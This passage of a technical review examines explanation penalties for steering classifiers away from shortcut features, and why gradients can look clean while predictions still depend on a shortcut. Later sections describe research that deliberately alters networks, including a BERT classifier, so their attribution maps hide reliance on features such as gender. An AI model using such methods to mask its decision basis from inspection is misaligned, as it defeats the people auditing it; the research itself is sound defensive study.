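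The attribution scores were less consistent than the accuracies. On the decoy digits, the gradient penalty reduced the share of the square highlighted from 23.1% to zero in gradient maps, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% in LIME maps. Accuracy had fully recovered, so a developer who looked only at LIME would have underestimated the improvement. Friedrich and colleagues describe this discrepancy as overfitting to the explanation method used in the loss.

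Penalties have also reduced reliance on planted words. Rieger and colleagues added "text" to every positive film review in a training set and "video" to every negative one. A recurrent network trained on these reviews scored 56.6% on reviews without the planted words, and adding the contextual decomposition penalty raised this to 75.4%. When "he" and "she" indicated the class instead, the penalty raised accuracy on test sentences containing those pronouns from 64.2% to 78.0%. These results measure the network's behaviour, though the misplaced-mask result makes it harder to credit the annotation for all of the gain.

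### Searching for another rule without a mask

All of these experiments needed someone to mark the shortcut. Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure called "find another explanation", which generates the masks automatically. It trains a network without a mask, marks the features with the largest input gradients, and trains a new network with a penalty on those features. It then adds the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeats:

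$$m^{(0)} = 0, \qquad \theta_t = \arg\min_\theta L\big(\theta, m^{(t)}\big), \qquad m^{(t+1)} = m^{(t)} \cup M_c\big[\nabla_x f_{\theta_t}\big].$$

Here $m^{(t)}$ is the mask in round $t$ and $\theta_t$ are the parameters of the network trained with it. The function $M_c$ marks every feature whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. Ross and colleagues often used $c = 0.67$, which tended to mark 2 to 5% of the features. The search ends when accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing, and a domain expert then chooses among the networks.

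On the toy colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third could use neither, and its accuracy was no better than guessing. This is indirect behavioural evidence that the gradients correctly showed which rules the networks used, since a network with some other way to classify the images would have kept its accuracy.

On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the baseline test accuracy even though nobody had marked the squares. In the last round some networks used the squares again, perhaps because the mask by then also covered much of the digits. On the iris and cancer data, later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy, as one would expect if they had stopped using the iris columns.

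The text experiment is harder to interpret because Ross and colleagues planted no shortcut in the data. Their first network distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The words with the largest gradients changed from round to round and mostly still looked sensible, while training accuracy stayed high and test accuracy fluctuated. This shows that several sets of words can separate the two newsgroups, but not that any of the networks had stopped using a shortcut.

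The procedure leaves the developer with a choice they cannot make from accuracy on ordinary data alone. Without a shifted test set, they have to rely on the saliency maps.

### Shortcuts that came with the data

Unlike planted squares, which researchers can randomise, the shortcut that Schramowski and colleagues studied was unintentional. Plant scientists had photographed discs cut from healthy and fungus-infected sugar-beet leaves, which lay on a nutrient gel. The gel reflected light differently under infected leaves. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths besides red, green and blue, classified the leaves with 99% accuracy. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the gel for infected samples, even when the leaf had visible spots.

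A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so the mask covered everything outside the leaf. Schramowski and colleagues then penalised gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the input. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell slightly, to 95%, and the explanation maps moved onto the leaf, often onto its spots.

The researchers had no images in which gel and disease were unrelated, so they replaced the background of the test images with a constant value. With the average of the background as the fill, the penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 87%. With the average of the whole image, it raised accuracy from 50% to 82%. Because the gain varied from 6 to 32 points depending on the fill, some of the larger gap may reflect how each network handles an unfamiliar background. The maps and the accuracies are consistent, however, so this is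 still one of the better demonstrations on data with an accidental shortcut.

The experiment on horses by Schramowski and colleagues is weaker. In a collection of everyday photographs, many horse pictures had a source tag in the lower left corner. After training with the penalty, the input gradients no longer highlighted the tag. The researchers judged the result by these gradients alone. Overall accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

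Recent work gives another reason to distrust such before-and-after maps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. Some networks saw a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some saw it equally often on both, and some never saw it. Only the first group learned to use it as a sign of "dog", yet five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, highlighted the watermark for all three groups. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in attribution, while the kind of training explained at most 3%. As with the hospital tags that Adebayo and colleagues planted, the highlighting did not show whether a network relied on the feature, so the disappearance of the source tag from the horse maps is hard to interpret.

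For the skin lesions, both accuracy and maps are available, but the accuracy test was poor. Rieger and colleagues tested on photographs without coloured patches and reported the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one. The AUC was 0.87 without a penalty and 0.89 with a contextual decomposition penalty, which also reduced the importance of the patches in Grad-CAM maps. However, a network trained only on photographs without patches scored 0.88, so training with patches had barely lowered the unpenalised network's score on this test, and a penalty could do very little to raise it.

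The input-gradient penalty did worse than no penalty, with an AUC of 0.75. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients impedes the learning of relevant features. This conclusion may be too strong, because memory limits forced them to use small batches and a low learning rate, and kept them from searching more widely for good settings.

Friedrich and colleagues also excluded photographs with patches from their test set, and none of their six methods improved accuracy. The Grad-CAM penalty cut the highlighted share of the patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. They take the cleaner maps as a sign that the method works, but the penalty optimised those maps directly, and they ran no insertion test like the one by Nauta and colleagues.

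### Penalising activations in deeper networks

Most of the early successes used small networks. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, found that gradient penalties were much less reliable in deeper networks. Input saliency maps showed little reliance on the marked region, but it still produced strong activations in later layers.

Their alternative penalises those activations directly. A convolutional layer keeps the spatial arrangement of the image, so the part of the layer that corresponds to the marked region is known. For a network with $L$ penalised layers, the targeted activation penalty is

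$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\|\, m^{(l)} \odot A^{(l)} \big\|_1 ,$$

where $A^{(l)}$ is the sum of layer $l$'s activations over its channels and $m^{(l)}$ is the mask, slightly enlarged and then shrunk to the size of that layer. The penalty needs no second derivatives. VGG-16 processed 11.8 batches per second with it, compared with 12.1 without a penalty and 2.6 with the input-gradient penalty.

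Zhang and colleagues measured success with a swap test. They marked each knee X-ray with a string of letters that revealed which of five grades of osteoarthritis the patient had, then shuffled the strings in the test images. Without a penalty, shuffling raised VGG-16's average error from 0.00 to 1.59 grades. With the activation penalty, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.59, not far above the 0.49 of a network trained on clean images. Results were similar for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. But when a vertical stripe replaced the letters, DenseNet-121's error rose from 0.53 to 0.85 even with the penalty.

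Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of every penalty using validation images with shuffled tags. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but most developers don't have such images. The results therefore show what the penalties can achieve with good tuning, rather than what developers could expect if they chose the strength by balancing the two loss terms.

### Training towards relevant features

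Some researchers use annotations of what a model *should* use, without knowing of any particular shortcut. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) applied this to text classifiers. Annotators marked the words that justified each label, and an added loss term pushed attribution towards those words and away from the rest. No version of the term significantly improved accuracy on new examples from the training dataset, but many improved it on other datasets. A classifier trained on short film reviews scored 89.8% on long ones without the added term, and 95.5% with a version based on the gradient multiplied by the input.

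They also tested on sentences that people had edited to change the correct answer. With the same version of the loss, the classifier got both the original and the edited text right for 81.5% of film reviews, up from 73.9%. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, this share hardly changed.

The evidence is behavioural and suggests that guidance can help even when nobody has identified a shortcut. But the gains depended heavily on how the guidance was implemented. With a learned attribution method and a different measure of agreement, accuracy on the long reviews dropped to 74.7%. Because Joshi and colleagues did not know which shortcuts their classifiers used, the improvements do not show that training removed a specific one.

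*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025) takes its target explanation from physics, not annotators. The network locates the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how each point on the surface has moved. Unguided networks tend to highlight the path of the crack, where the measurements contain artefacts. A standard formula from fracture mechanics, the Williams series, describes the stress around a crack tip. Talies and colleagues fitted it to each measurement and used the areas of high stress as the target.

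Their loss adds the mismatch between a Grad-CAM++ map $\Phi$ and the target $\hat\Phi$ to the ordinary segmentation loss:

$$L = L_{\text{segmentation}} + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(\Phi, \hat\Phi)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern. Ten networks per target trained for 30 passes through the data without the new term and 370 with it. The segmentation loss on validation data fell from 0.72 to 0.67. On measurements from a different experiment, the share of images in which the network marked exactly one connected region rose from 86% to 94%. This criterion is loose because the region can still be in the wrong place.

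The improvement on new data appeared when the target was 1 in areas of high stress and 0 elsewhere, but not when the target faded gradually with the stress. Although the gradual target gave an equally good validation loss, the share on the new measurements dropped to 67%, below that of the unguided networks.

Talies and colleagues also trained networks towards misleading targets in the image corners. The maps shifted towards the corners, although they matched these targets less well, and the segmentation loss was no worse than without guidance. A network can therefore learn to highlight a largely irrelevant area and still do its task. In an ablation test, Talies and colleagues deleted the highlighted pixels first and measured how quickly the output deteriorated. Training towards the binary stress target made it deteriorate faster, whereas training towards the corners made it deteriorate more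 slowly. The evidence for the physical target therefore includes the network's behaviour as well as its attribution maps.

### What the successes have in common

Later comparisons have tied the success of explanation penalties to particular conditions, although early results suggested that they worked more generally. In the clearest cases, the shortcut occupies its own region, the mask covers that region, and the network is small. These cases also use a test that breaks the link between shortcut and label, which is the only way to find out whether the penalty worked. The evidence that the other three conditions matter varies in strength.

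The success of an explanation penalty seems to depend most on whether the shortcut occupies a separate region of the image. Rieger and colleagues coloured each digit class differently in training and inverted the colours in the test set. Colour and shape occupied the same pixels, so they had no region to mark and penalised the contributions of single pixels instead. Test accuracy was 0.2% both without a penalty and with the input-gradient penalty. It was 10%, the same as guessing, with a penalty on expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients. With a penalty on contextual decomposition it was 31%, still far below the accuracy of an ordinary digit classifier.

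An explanation penalty can improve accuracy even when the masks cover only part of the shortcut. When Friedrich and colleagues marked only the top half of each grey square, the gradient penalty still improved accuracy by 19.6 points on digits, compared with 19.9 for full masks, and by 24.2 points on clothing, compared with 31.1. The two halves of a square look the same, so training a convolutional network to ignore one may largely remove its response to the other.

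The sugar-beet experiment suggests that the network also needs a good alternative to the shortcut. With ordinary colour images, Schramowski and colleagues could not get their network to ignore the background fully, whatever settings they tried. They used the same kind of mask as for the hyperspectral images, but the leaf carried less information about the disease in the colour images. In Decoy MNIST, the alternative is a clearly written digit, which even a small network can recognise.

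Network size affects how well an input-gradient penalty works, but depth alone does not make it fail. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the penalty fully protected a two-layer convolutional network on Decoy MNIST and also worked for VGG-16 on chest X-rays with planted tags. It failed for DenseNet-121 on the same X-rays, but tuning had selected a penalty weight of only $10^{-7}$, which left the gradients on the tags about as large as without a penalty.

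On the knee X-rays, the penalty shrank VGG-16's gradients on the tags. The share of the tag's pixels that ranked among the quarter of the image with the largest gradients fell from 66% without the penalty to 2% with it, almost the same as for a network trained on clean images. Yet when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the tags, the average error still rose from 0.28 to 1.17 grades.

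## Why a gradient can be near zero while the prediction depends on the feature

A model with only two inputs can reproduce what happened on the knee X-rays, where the tags no longer stood out in VGG-16's gradients but shuffling them still changed its diagnoses. Let the core feature $c$ and the shortcut feature $s$ each be $+1$ or $-1$. They are equal in every training example, and the correct class is "positive" when $c = 1$. The model predicts "positive" when its logit is above zero, and the logit is

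$$z(c,s) = 0.5c + \tanh(5s).$$

The tanh function climbs steeply from $-1$ to $1$ around zero and then levels off, so its slope at the training points is tiny:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s} = 5\big(1-\tanh^2(5s)\big) \approx 0.0009 \quad\text{at } s = \pm 1 .$$

An explanation penalty adds up the squares of such slopes, and this square is about 0.0000008. Even with $\lambda_1 = 1000$, the weight Ross and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the penalty adds less than 0.001 to a cross-entropy of about 0.2. The gradient on $c$ is 0.5, about 550 times the gradient on the shortcut feature, so in a saliency map the model would appear to use almost only the core feature.

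Unlike the gradient, a swap test shows that the prediction depends on $s$. Changing $s$ from 1 to $-1$ while $c$ stays at 1 moves the logit from 1.5 to $-0.5$, which reverses the decision. Changing $c$ instead moves the logit from 1.5 to 0.5 without changing the decision. The model follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree, so its accuracy on a test set with the shortcut reversed would be zero.

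Training can push a model into this state. To see how, we can replace the second term with $a\tanh(ks)$, where $a$ sets how much the shortcut counts and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The table shows the effect of increasing $k$ while $a$ stays at 1.

| $k$ | Gradient on $s$ at the training points | Its square | Change in logit when $s$ flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.020 | 1.93 |
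| 3 | 0.030 | 0.00088 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 0.0000008 | 2.00 |

The penalty falls by a factor of more than 200,000 while reliance on the shortcut rises. Once $k$ is above about 0.77, increasing it lowers both the penalty and the cross-entropy. The developer wants training to shrink $a$ instead, but at $k = 5$, even with $\lambda_1 = 1000$, the penalty pushes $a$ down about 100 times more weakly than the cross-entropy pushes it up.

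The slope can also be exactly zero. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, u)$ for an input $u$. The difference between two ReLUs, $\max(0, s+0.5) - \max(0, s-0.5)$, is 0 at $s=-1$ and 1 at $s=1$, and its slope is zero at both points.

Integrated gradients would reveal the shortcut in the tanh model. Along the straight line from the baseline $c = s = 0$ to the input $c = s = 1$, the method adds up the slopes on the steep part of the curve too:

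$$\mathrm{IG}_s = \int_0^1 5\big(1-\tanh^2(5\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha = \tanh(5) \approx 0.9999, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_c = 0.5 .$$

The shortcut gets two-thirds of the credit, but this share depends on the baseline. With a baseline of $s = 1$, the score of $s$ would be zero, because the formula multiplies the integral by the difference between the input and the baseline.

A model can rely on a feature even if its gradient with respect to that feature is zero on every possible image. Pixel brightness $s$ takes whole values from 0 to 255. The function $s - \sin(2\pi s)/(2\pi)$ has slope $1-\cos(2\pi s)$, which is zero at every whole number. Yet the function rises by 25 when the brightness rises by 25, the step between one digit and the next in Decoy MNIST. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a function, but gradients measured on real images could not rule it out.

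### Which output the penalty differentiates

Penalties also differ in which output of the model they differentiate, and each choice has its own blind spot. Take two classes, let $z$ be the difference between their logits, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the probability of the correct class. Then

$$\nabla\big(\log p + \log(1-p)\big) = (1-2p)\,\nabla z, \qquad \nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z, \qquad \nabla(-\log p) = -(1-p)\,\nabla z .$$

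The gradients of the summed log-probabilities in the 2017 loss, of the probability itself, and of the cross-entropy are each the logit gradient times a factor that depends on the model's confidence. The table gives the size of that factor.

| Output | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ | $p=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between logits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summed log-probabilities | 0 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
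| Probability | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.001 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A penalty on the gradient of the probability almost disappears once the model is confident, even for a linear model. If $z = ws$, so that the model uses only the shortcut, the gradient of the probability at the training points falls from 0.20 with $w = 1$ to 0.00045 with $w = 10$. Raising $w$ also improves the cross-entropy, so training can reduce both terms while the model still relies entirely on the shortcut. The contrast version of GradMask would have this weakness if its two outputs were probabilities instead of logits, because the gradient of their difference would then be $2p(1-p)\nabla z$.

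The summed log-probabilities work better on examples the model has already learned, where $p$ and the factor are both close to 1. But the factor is zero at $p = 0.5$, so a model can also reach zero penalty by predicting 0.5 for everything. This may be part of the reason Ross and colleagues saw random guessing when they set $\lambda_1$ far too high.

With more than two classes, the terms of the sum can also cancel. For $K$ classes with logits $z_j$ and probabilities $p_j$, the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is $\sum_j (1-Kp_j)\nabla z_j$. If there are three classes and the model is almost certain of the first, this is close to $\nabla z_2 + \nabla z_3 - 2\nabla z_1$. A shortcut that raises $z_2$ and lowers $z_3$ by the same amount adds nothing to the penalty, but it could decide the prediction on an image where the first class is less likely.

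Penalising a single logit has a more basic problem. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what follows if someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit $f_i(x)$:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad \nabla\big(f_i(x)+g(x)\big) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x).$$

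Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit changes no probabilities, but it does change the gradient of every logit. For example, if the two logits are $3s$ and $-3s$, subtracting $3s$ from both leaves $0$ and $-6s$. The difference is still $6s$, so every prediction is the same, but the first logit no longer depends on $s$. Integrated gradients and occlusion scores for that logit would also be zero. The basic version of GradMask penalises one class's output, so it can miss this dependence if the output is a logit. The contrast version avoids this problem because it penalises the difference between outputs, where $g$ cancels.

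*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. An altered copy of the network gave the same probabilities as the original. Heat maps computed from the copy's logits tended to highlight the upper left corner regardless of the class, while those computed from its probabilities matched the original's.

Ablation tests have the same ambiguity if they measure a single logit, as Wang and Lu's $\Delta(x)$ does. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probabilities or accuracy instead. They also show that the gradient of the loss, which $g$ does not affect, can differ greatly between two models with nearly equal losses. A ripple in the loss only 0.01 high can have a slope of 10 if it is narrow enough. The size of a gradient, whether large or small, can therefore be misleading about how much the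 prediction depends on the feature.

### Zero slope at every training point

The functions above were built by hand. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) analyse the function that a standard method fits to data when the gradient on the shortcut is zero at every training point. They use a Gaussian process, which starts from a probability distribution over smooth functions and updates it on the data. Their inputs have two features, and the second, $x_2$, is the shortcut.

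How smooth the functions are depends on a length scale $\theta$ for each feature. It is roughly the distance over which the function's values stay related. A case with one training point shows why it matters. Suppose that the point is at $x_2 = 0$, the output there is 1 and the slope along $x_2$ is 0. If $x_1$ stays fixed, the average of the functions that fit these facts is

$$f(x_2) = e^{-x_2^2/(2\theta^2)} .$$

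The slope at the training point is exactly zero for every $\theta$, but moving the shortcut by 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0.14 when $\theta = 1$ and only to 0.98 when $\theta = 10$. The distance over which the prediction stays nearly constant depends on how smooth the function is.

Theorem 1 of Heo and colleagues extends this to many training points and unknown length scales. They give $1/\theta^2$ a gamma distribution with mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a small $\alpha/\beta$ means long length scales and very smooth functions. For a shift $\delta$ in the shortcut, they derive

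$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a quantity that grows at the stated rate. They conclude that the output can be insensitive to the shortcut only if $\alpha/\beta$ is very small. A developer could in principle choose a long length scale for the shortcut alone, but they note that deep networks offer no such setting, so the smoothing has to apply to every feature.

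The proof of the bound assumes that the input's distance from all the training data is large compared with the shift $\delta$, and the $\Theta$ notation omits constants and their signs. The right-hand side keeps growing with $x_2$, but the fitted function flattens out far from the data, so the inequality cannot hold at every distance. The bound is therefore better evidence for the role of smoothness than for the size of the error.

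A result about Gaussian processes applies only partly to neural networks. It shows that a well-behaved method can have correct outputs and zero slopes at the training points and still use the shortcut, but not how much a particular network will rely on one. Far from its data, this Gaussian process returns to a constant, while a ReLU network continues in a straight line. Gradient descent also finds just one of the many networks that fit the data, and in practice a penalty makes the slopes small rather than exactly zero.

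Heo and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane, where the horizontal coordinate was the core feature and the vertical one the shortcut. A model that ignored the shortcut would separate the classes with vertical lines. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical around the training points but bent in between and beyond them. Moving a point up or down could therefore change its predicted class, even though the gradient on the vertical coordinate was close to zero at every training point. The boundary straightened only when they used very strong weight decay, with a value of 1. Their method, which alters the marked features during training, gave nearly vertical lines without any weight decay.

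Their appendix gives a related formula for two-layer ReLU networks. If the gradient with respect to the shortcut is zero at a training point, the change in output after a shift $\Delta x$ in the shortcut is of order $(\|w\|^2 + \|b\|^2)\,\|\Delta x\|$, where $w$ and $b$ are the weights of the two layers. The output can still change because the gradient at a point involves only the units active there, and a shift can activate others. Heo and colleagues state the formula as the exact order of the change, but the last step of their proof supports only an upper bound. Small weights therefore limit reliance on the shortcut, but the proof does not establish that large weights cause it.

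A standard bound from calculus shows how much smoothing is enough. If the slope on $s$ at a training point is at most $\varepsilon$, and the second derivative along $s$ never exceeds $M$ in size, then

$$|z(c,s+\delta) - z(c,s)| \;\le\; \varepsilon|\delta| + \tfrac12 M\delta^2 .$$

For the tanh model, $M$ is about 19, so the bound allows flipping $s$ to change the logit by as much as 38. It does not rule out the true change, which is 2. To guarantee a change below 0.1, $M$ would have to be less than 0.05, nearly 400 times smaller.

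A model this smooth can still use a core feature whose effect on the output is linear, because a linear function has no curvature, but recognising the shape of a digit or the edge of a lesion requires sharper responses. Weight decay shrinks useful slopes along with unwanted curvature, so a developer who relies on it to make the penalty work may lose accuracy on the intended task.

### Directions that the training data leave open

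In the two-input example, every training point lies on the line $c = s$. The logits $1.5c$, $1.5s$ and $0.5c + s$ are equal on that line and differ everywhere else, so no amount of data from the line can distinguish them.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) generalises this picture. Photographs have many thousands of pixel values, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways. The paper assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions inside an input space with $D$ dimensions, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Predictions on the data determine the model's slopes in the $d$ directions along the surface, but not in the other $D-d$ directions.

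They prove that for any classifier with bounded slopes and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the surface where the data lie but has a gradient map close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the two maps is at most $d/D$, where $d$ is the number of ways the data can vary and $D$ is the number of pixels. For data that varied in 10 ways and images with 1,000 pixels, the bound would be 0.01. The two classifiers have the same training, validation and test error, so you can't tell from accuracy which gradient map a model has.

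This explains why predictions do not determine the gradient, but not why an explanation penalty fails. The ISIC archive has no photograph of a malignant lesion with a coloured patch beside it, so such an image is off the data surface. The labels fix the model's output on the surface, and a gradient penalty restricts its slope there. Neither restricts the output for that image, which is a large step away.

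Anders and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a bank that decides on loans. Its model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income 0.1. If the data also include tax, which is always 40% of income, then a second model can make the same decision for every applicant while its explanations point to income and tax. The gradient on gender is still 0.9, but it looks small beside the much larger financial scores, so a person comparing the scores would conclude that gender hardly matters. A penalty on the gradient's absolute size would catch this model, so the example shows a problem with reading relative scores more than a problem with explanation penalties.

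Their image experiments are closer to the problem. They altered networks for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 so that the explanation maps showed the number 42. The maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single altered network produced misleading maps with three methods: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients are vulnerable because their path from a blank image to the input image runs mostly through faded images, which are also off the data surface.

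As a remedy, Anders and colleagues project each explanation onto the directions along the data surface. This made the explanations much harder to manipulate, although estimating the surface for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four GPUs. However, projection cannot separate a shortcut from a core feature that always accompanies it. On the line $c = s$, it replaces the gradients for $c$ and $s$ with their average. The logits $1.5c$ and $1.5s$ therefore both get a score of 0.75 for each feature, even though $1.5c$ ignores the shortcut and $1.5s$ uses only the shortcut.

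A gradient can also change abruptly between two nearly identical images. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs without changing the network. For each of six explanation methods, they took 100 ImageNet photographs and found barely visible changes that turned the explanation map into that of a different photograph. VGG-16's classification stayed the same in every case, and its outputs barely changed.

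Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this to curvature. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the output stays constant. They prove that the direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. ReLU networks have sharp kinks where a unit switches on, so their curvature has no upper limit there. Computing the explanation with a smoothed version of the ReLU limits the curvature, and in their experiments this largely recovered the original explanation maps.

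An explanation penalty may therefore lower the gradient on one training photograph without lowering it on a slightly different one. Smoothing the explanation would make the penalty cover a wider neighbourhood around each photograph, but replacing a whole patch with skin is a much larger change than smoothed explanations describe.

### Models with deliberately altered gradients

Two further studies deliberately altered trained models and measured how much their predictions changed. They show that altering a network of practical size can make its gradients misleading while barely changing its predictions.

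In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered classifiers based on BERT, a widely used language model, to make the first word of every text look important, whatever it was. The altered classifier gave the same prediction as the original 99% of the time on film reviews, and 98% of the time when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often the first word had the highest importance score, in per cent, before and after the alteration.

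| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over small amounts of noise, was almost as easy to mislead as the plain gradient. Integrated gradients barely changed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to implementation invariance, the property that two models with equal outputs on all inputs get equal scores. The plain gradient has that property too, so it cannot be the whole reason. Integrated gradients must also add up to a difference in output, which probably leaves less room for slopes that have little effect on the output.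 But they can still be misled. In another version of the sentiment classifier, the first word had the highest integrated gradient in 47.8% of the reviews.

The experiment with biographies comes closest to a hidden shortcut. Wang and colleagues made female surgeons and male physicians rare in the data, so that gender predicted the profession. The gradient gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15% more attribution than the average word in the original classifier, but 56% less than the average word in an altered version. Accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.5%, so the altered classifier probably still used the pronouns much as before. Integrated gradients continued to give them more attribution than average.

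*You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) is more directly relevant to explanation penalties because its training loss is almost the same as one. The researchers continued training networks on tables of personal data, adding a term to the loss that grows with the gradient on one column, such as gender, age or race. A developer who marked that column as irrelevant would use nearly the same loss to try to make the model ignore it.

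The column's attribution fell under all six explanation methods tested, on four datasets and for people who were not in the training data. In an income dataset, the gradient at first ranked gender among the five most important features for about 1,985 people, and afterwards for almost none. The count fell from about 4,510 to 5 for integrated gradients and from about 4,029 to 29 for LIME.

Dimanov and colleagues then compared these networks with others for which the column had the same value for everyone. The networks trained with the gradient term were clearly more accurate, which suggests that they were still using the column. With a binary column such as gender, a network can be flat at both 0 and 1 and still give different outputs for them, as in the tanh example.

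This evidence is weaker than a swap test. The altered networks' predictions also differed from the originals' on 7% to 19% of the test data, and their accuracy was about 2 to 6 percentage points lower, so their behaviour had changed along with their explanations. LIME uses predictions on altered inputs instead of gradients, and its low scores suggest that reliance on the column fell to some extent. The most likely interpretation is that training removed part of the reliance and hid part of it. The study's fairness measures do not settle whether the networks still relied on the column, because they rose for some columns and fell for others, and a model can treat two groups unequally without using the column that distinguishes them.

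### Whether worst cases matter for ordinary training

People produced most of these misleading gradients deliberately, but a developer who adds an explanation penalty isn't trying to deceive anyone. Wang and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case stress test. In their preliminary experiments, training language classifiers directly towards misleading gradients noticeably reduced accuracy. The theorem by Anders and colleagues establishes that a misleading classifier exists among all possible functions, but not that gradient descent would find it. On Decoy MNIST, gradient descent found networks that actually ignored the squares.

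Gradients in ordinary networks are also more informative than we would expect from these results. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because logits also partly reflect how typical an image is of its class. They trained several versions of ResNet-18 on small photographs in 100 classes. The ordinary version reached 78.0% accuracy. A version trained to make the logits worse at describing typical images reached 74.9%, and its gradients were the noisiest and the least useful for finding pixels the network could do without. A version with a penalty on the whole gradient reached 76.6%, and its gradients were more useful than those of the ordinary version.

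So penalising gradients does not automatically make them misleading. But that penalty treated all pixels alike, whereas a mask-based penalty targets the shortcut. Oddly, the penalised network's gradients were also better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels the ordinary network could do without. Gradient maps may therefore look sensible partly because they reflect the images, not just how the model decides.

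Nobody tried to mislead anyone with the bent boundary in the experiment by Heo and colleagues, or with VGG-16 on the knee X-rays, but explanations can mislead without bad intent because intent is not part of the loss. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, defines model manipulation as changing a model's explanations while keeping its predictions approximately the same. Training with an explanation penalty favors nearly the same combination on the training data, with correct labels and low attribution on the marked features. The developer also wants the predictions to change where the shortcut and the core feature disagree, but if the training set contains no such examples, the loss is the same whether or not they change.

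Which solution training finds then depends largely on which is easier to learn. In the two-input model, a steeper curve lowers both the penalty and the cross-entropy, while giving up the shortcut raises the cross-entropy until the weight on the core feature has grown enough to compensate. The core feature is easy to learn when it is a clearly written digit, but much harder when the network has to grade osteoarthritis from the shape of a joint. In that case, flattening the gradient around the tags may be the easier solution. The successes on Decoy MNIST and the failure on the knee X-rays fit this account, but they cannot confirm it because the two experiments also differed in network size and in the kind of shortcut.

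## A 2026 benchmark that scored explanations and behaviour separately

In November 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues published a benchmark that scores behaviour and explanations separately. Using a single set of images, they planted three kinds of shortcut at three strengths and trained two networks with four additions to the loss. The additions that acted on the attribution mainly improved the attribution. The clearest improvement in behaviour came from training on images with the background removed.

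### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues make each image by pasting an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures in ten classes, onto a photograph from CIFAR-10. They choose the garment's size, rotation and position at random. Because they place the garment themselves, they know which pixels belong to it, and the mask marks all the others as irrelevant. The network has to name the garment.

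One shortcut is a coloured patch in the corner, much like the square in Decoy MNIST. Another is the background, where each class of clothing tends to appear on one class of CIFAR-10 photograph. The third is a tint over the entire image. Each cue matches the garment's class with probability $p$, set to 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. With ten classes, a random cue would match 10% of the time, so even the weakest of these shortcuts is informative. The benchmark also includes a clean version with no shortcut.

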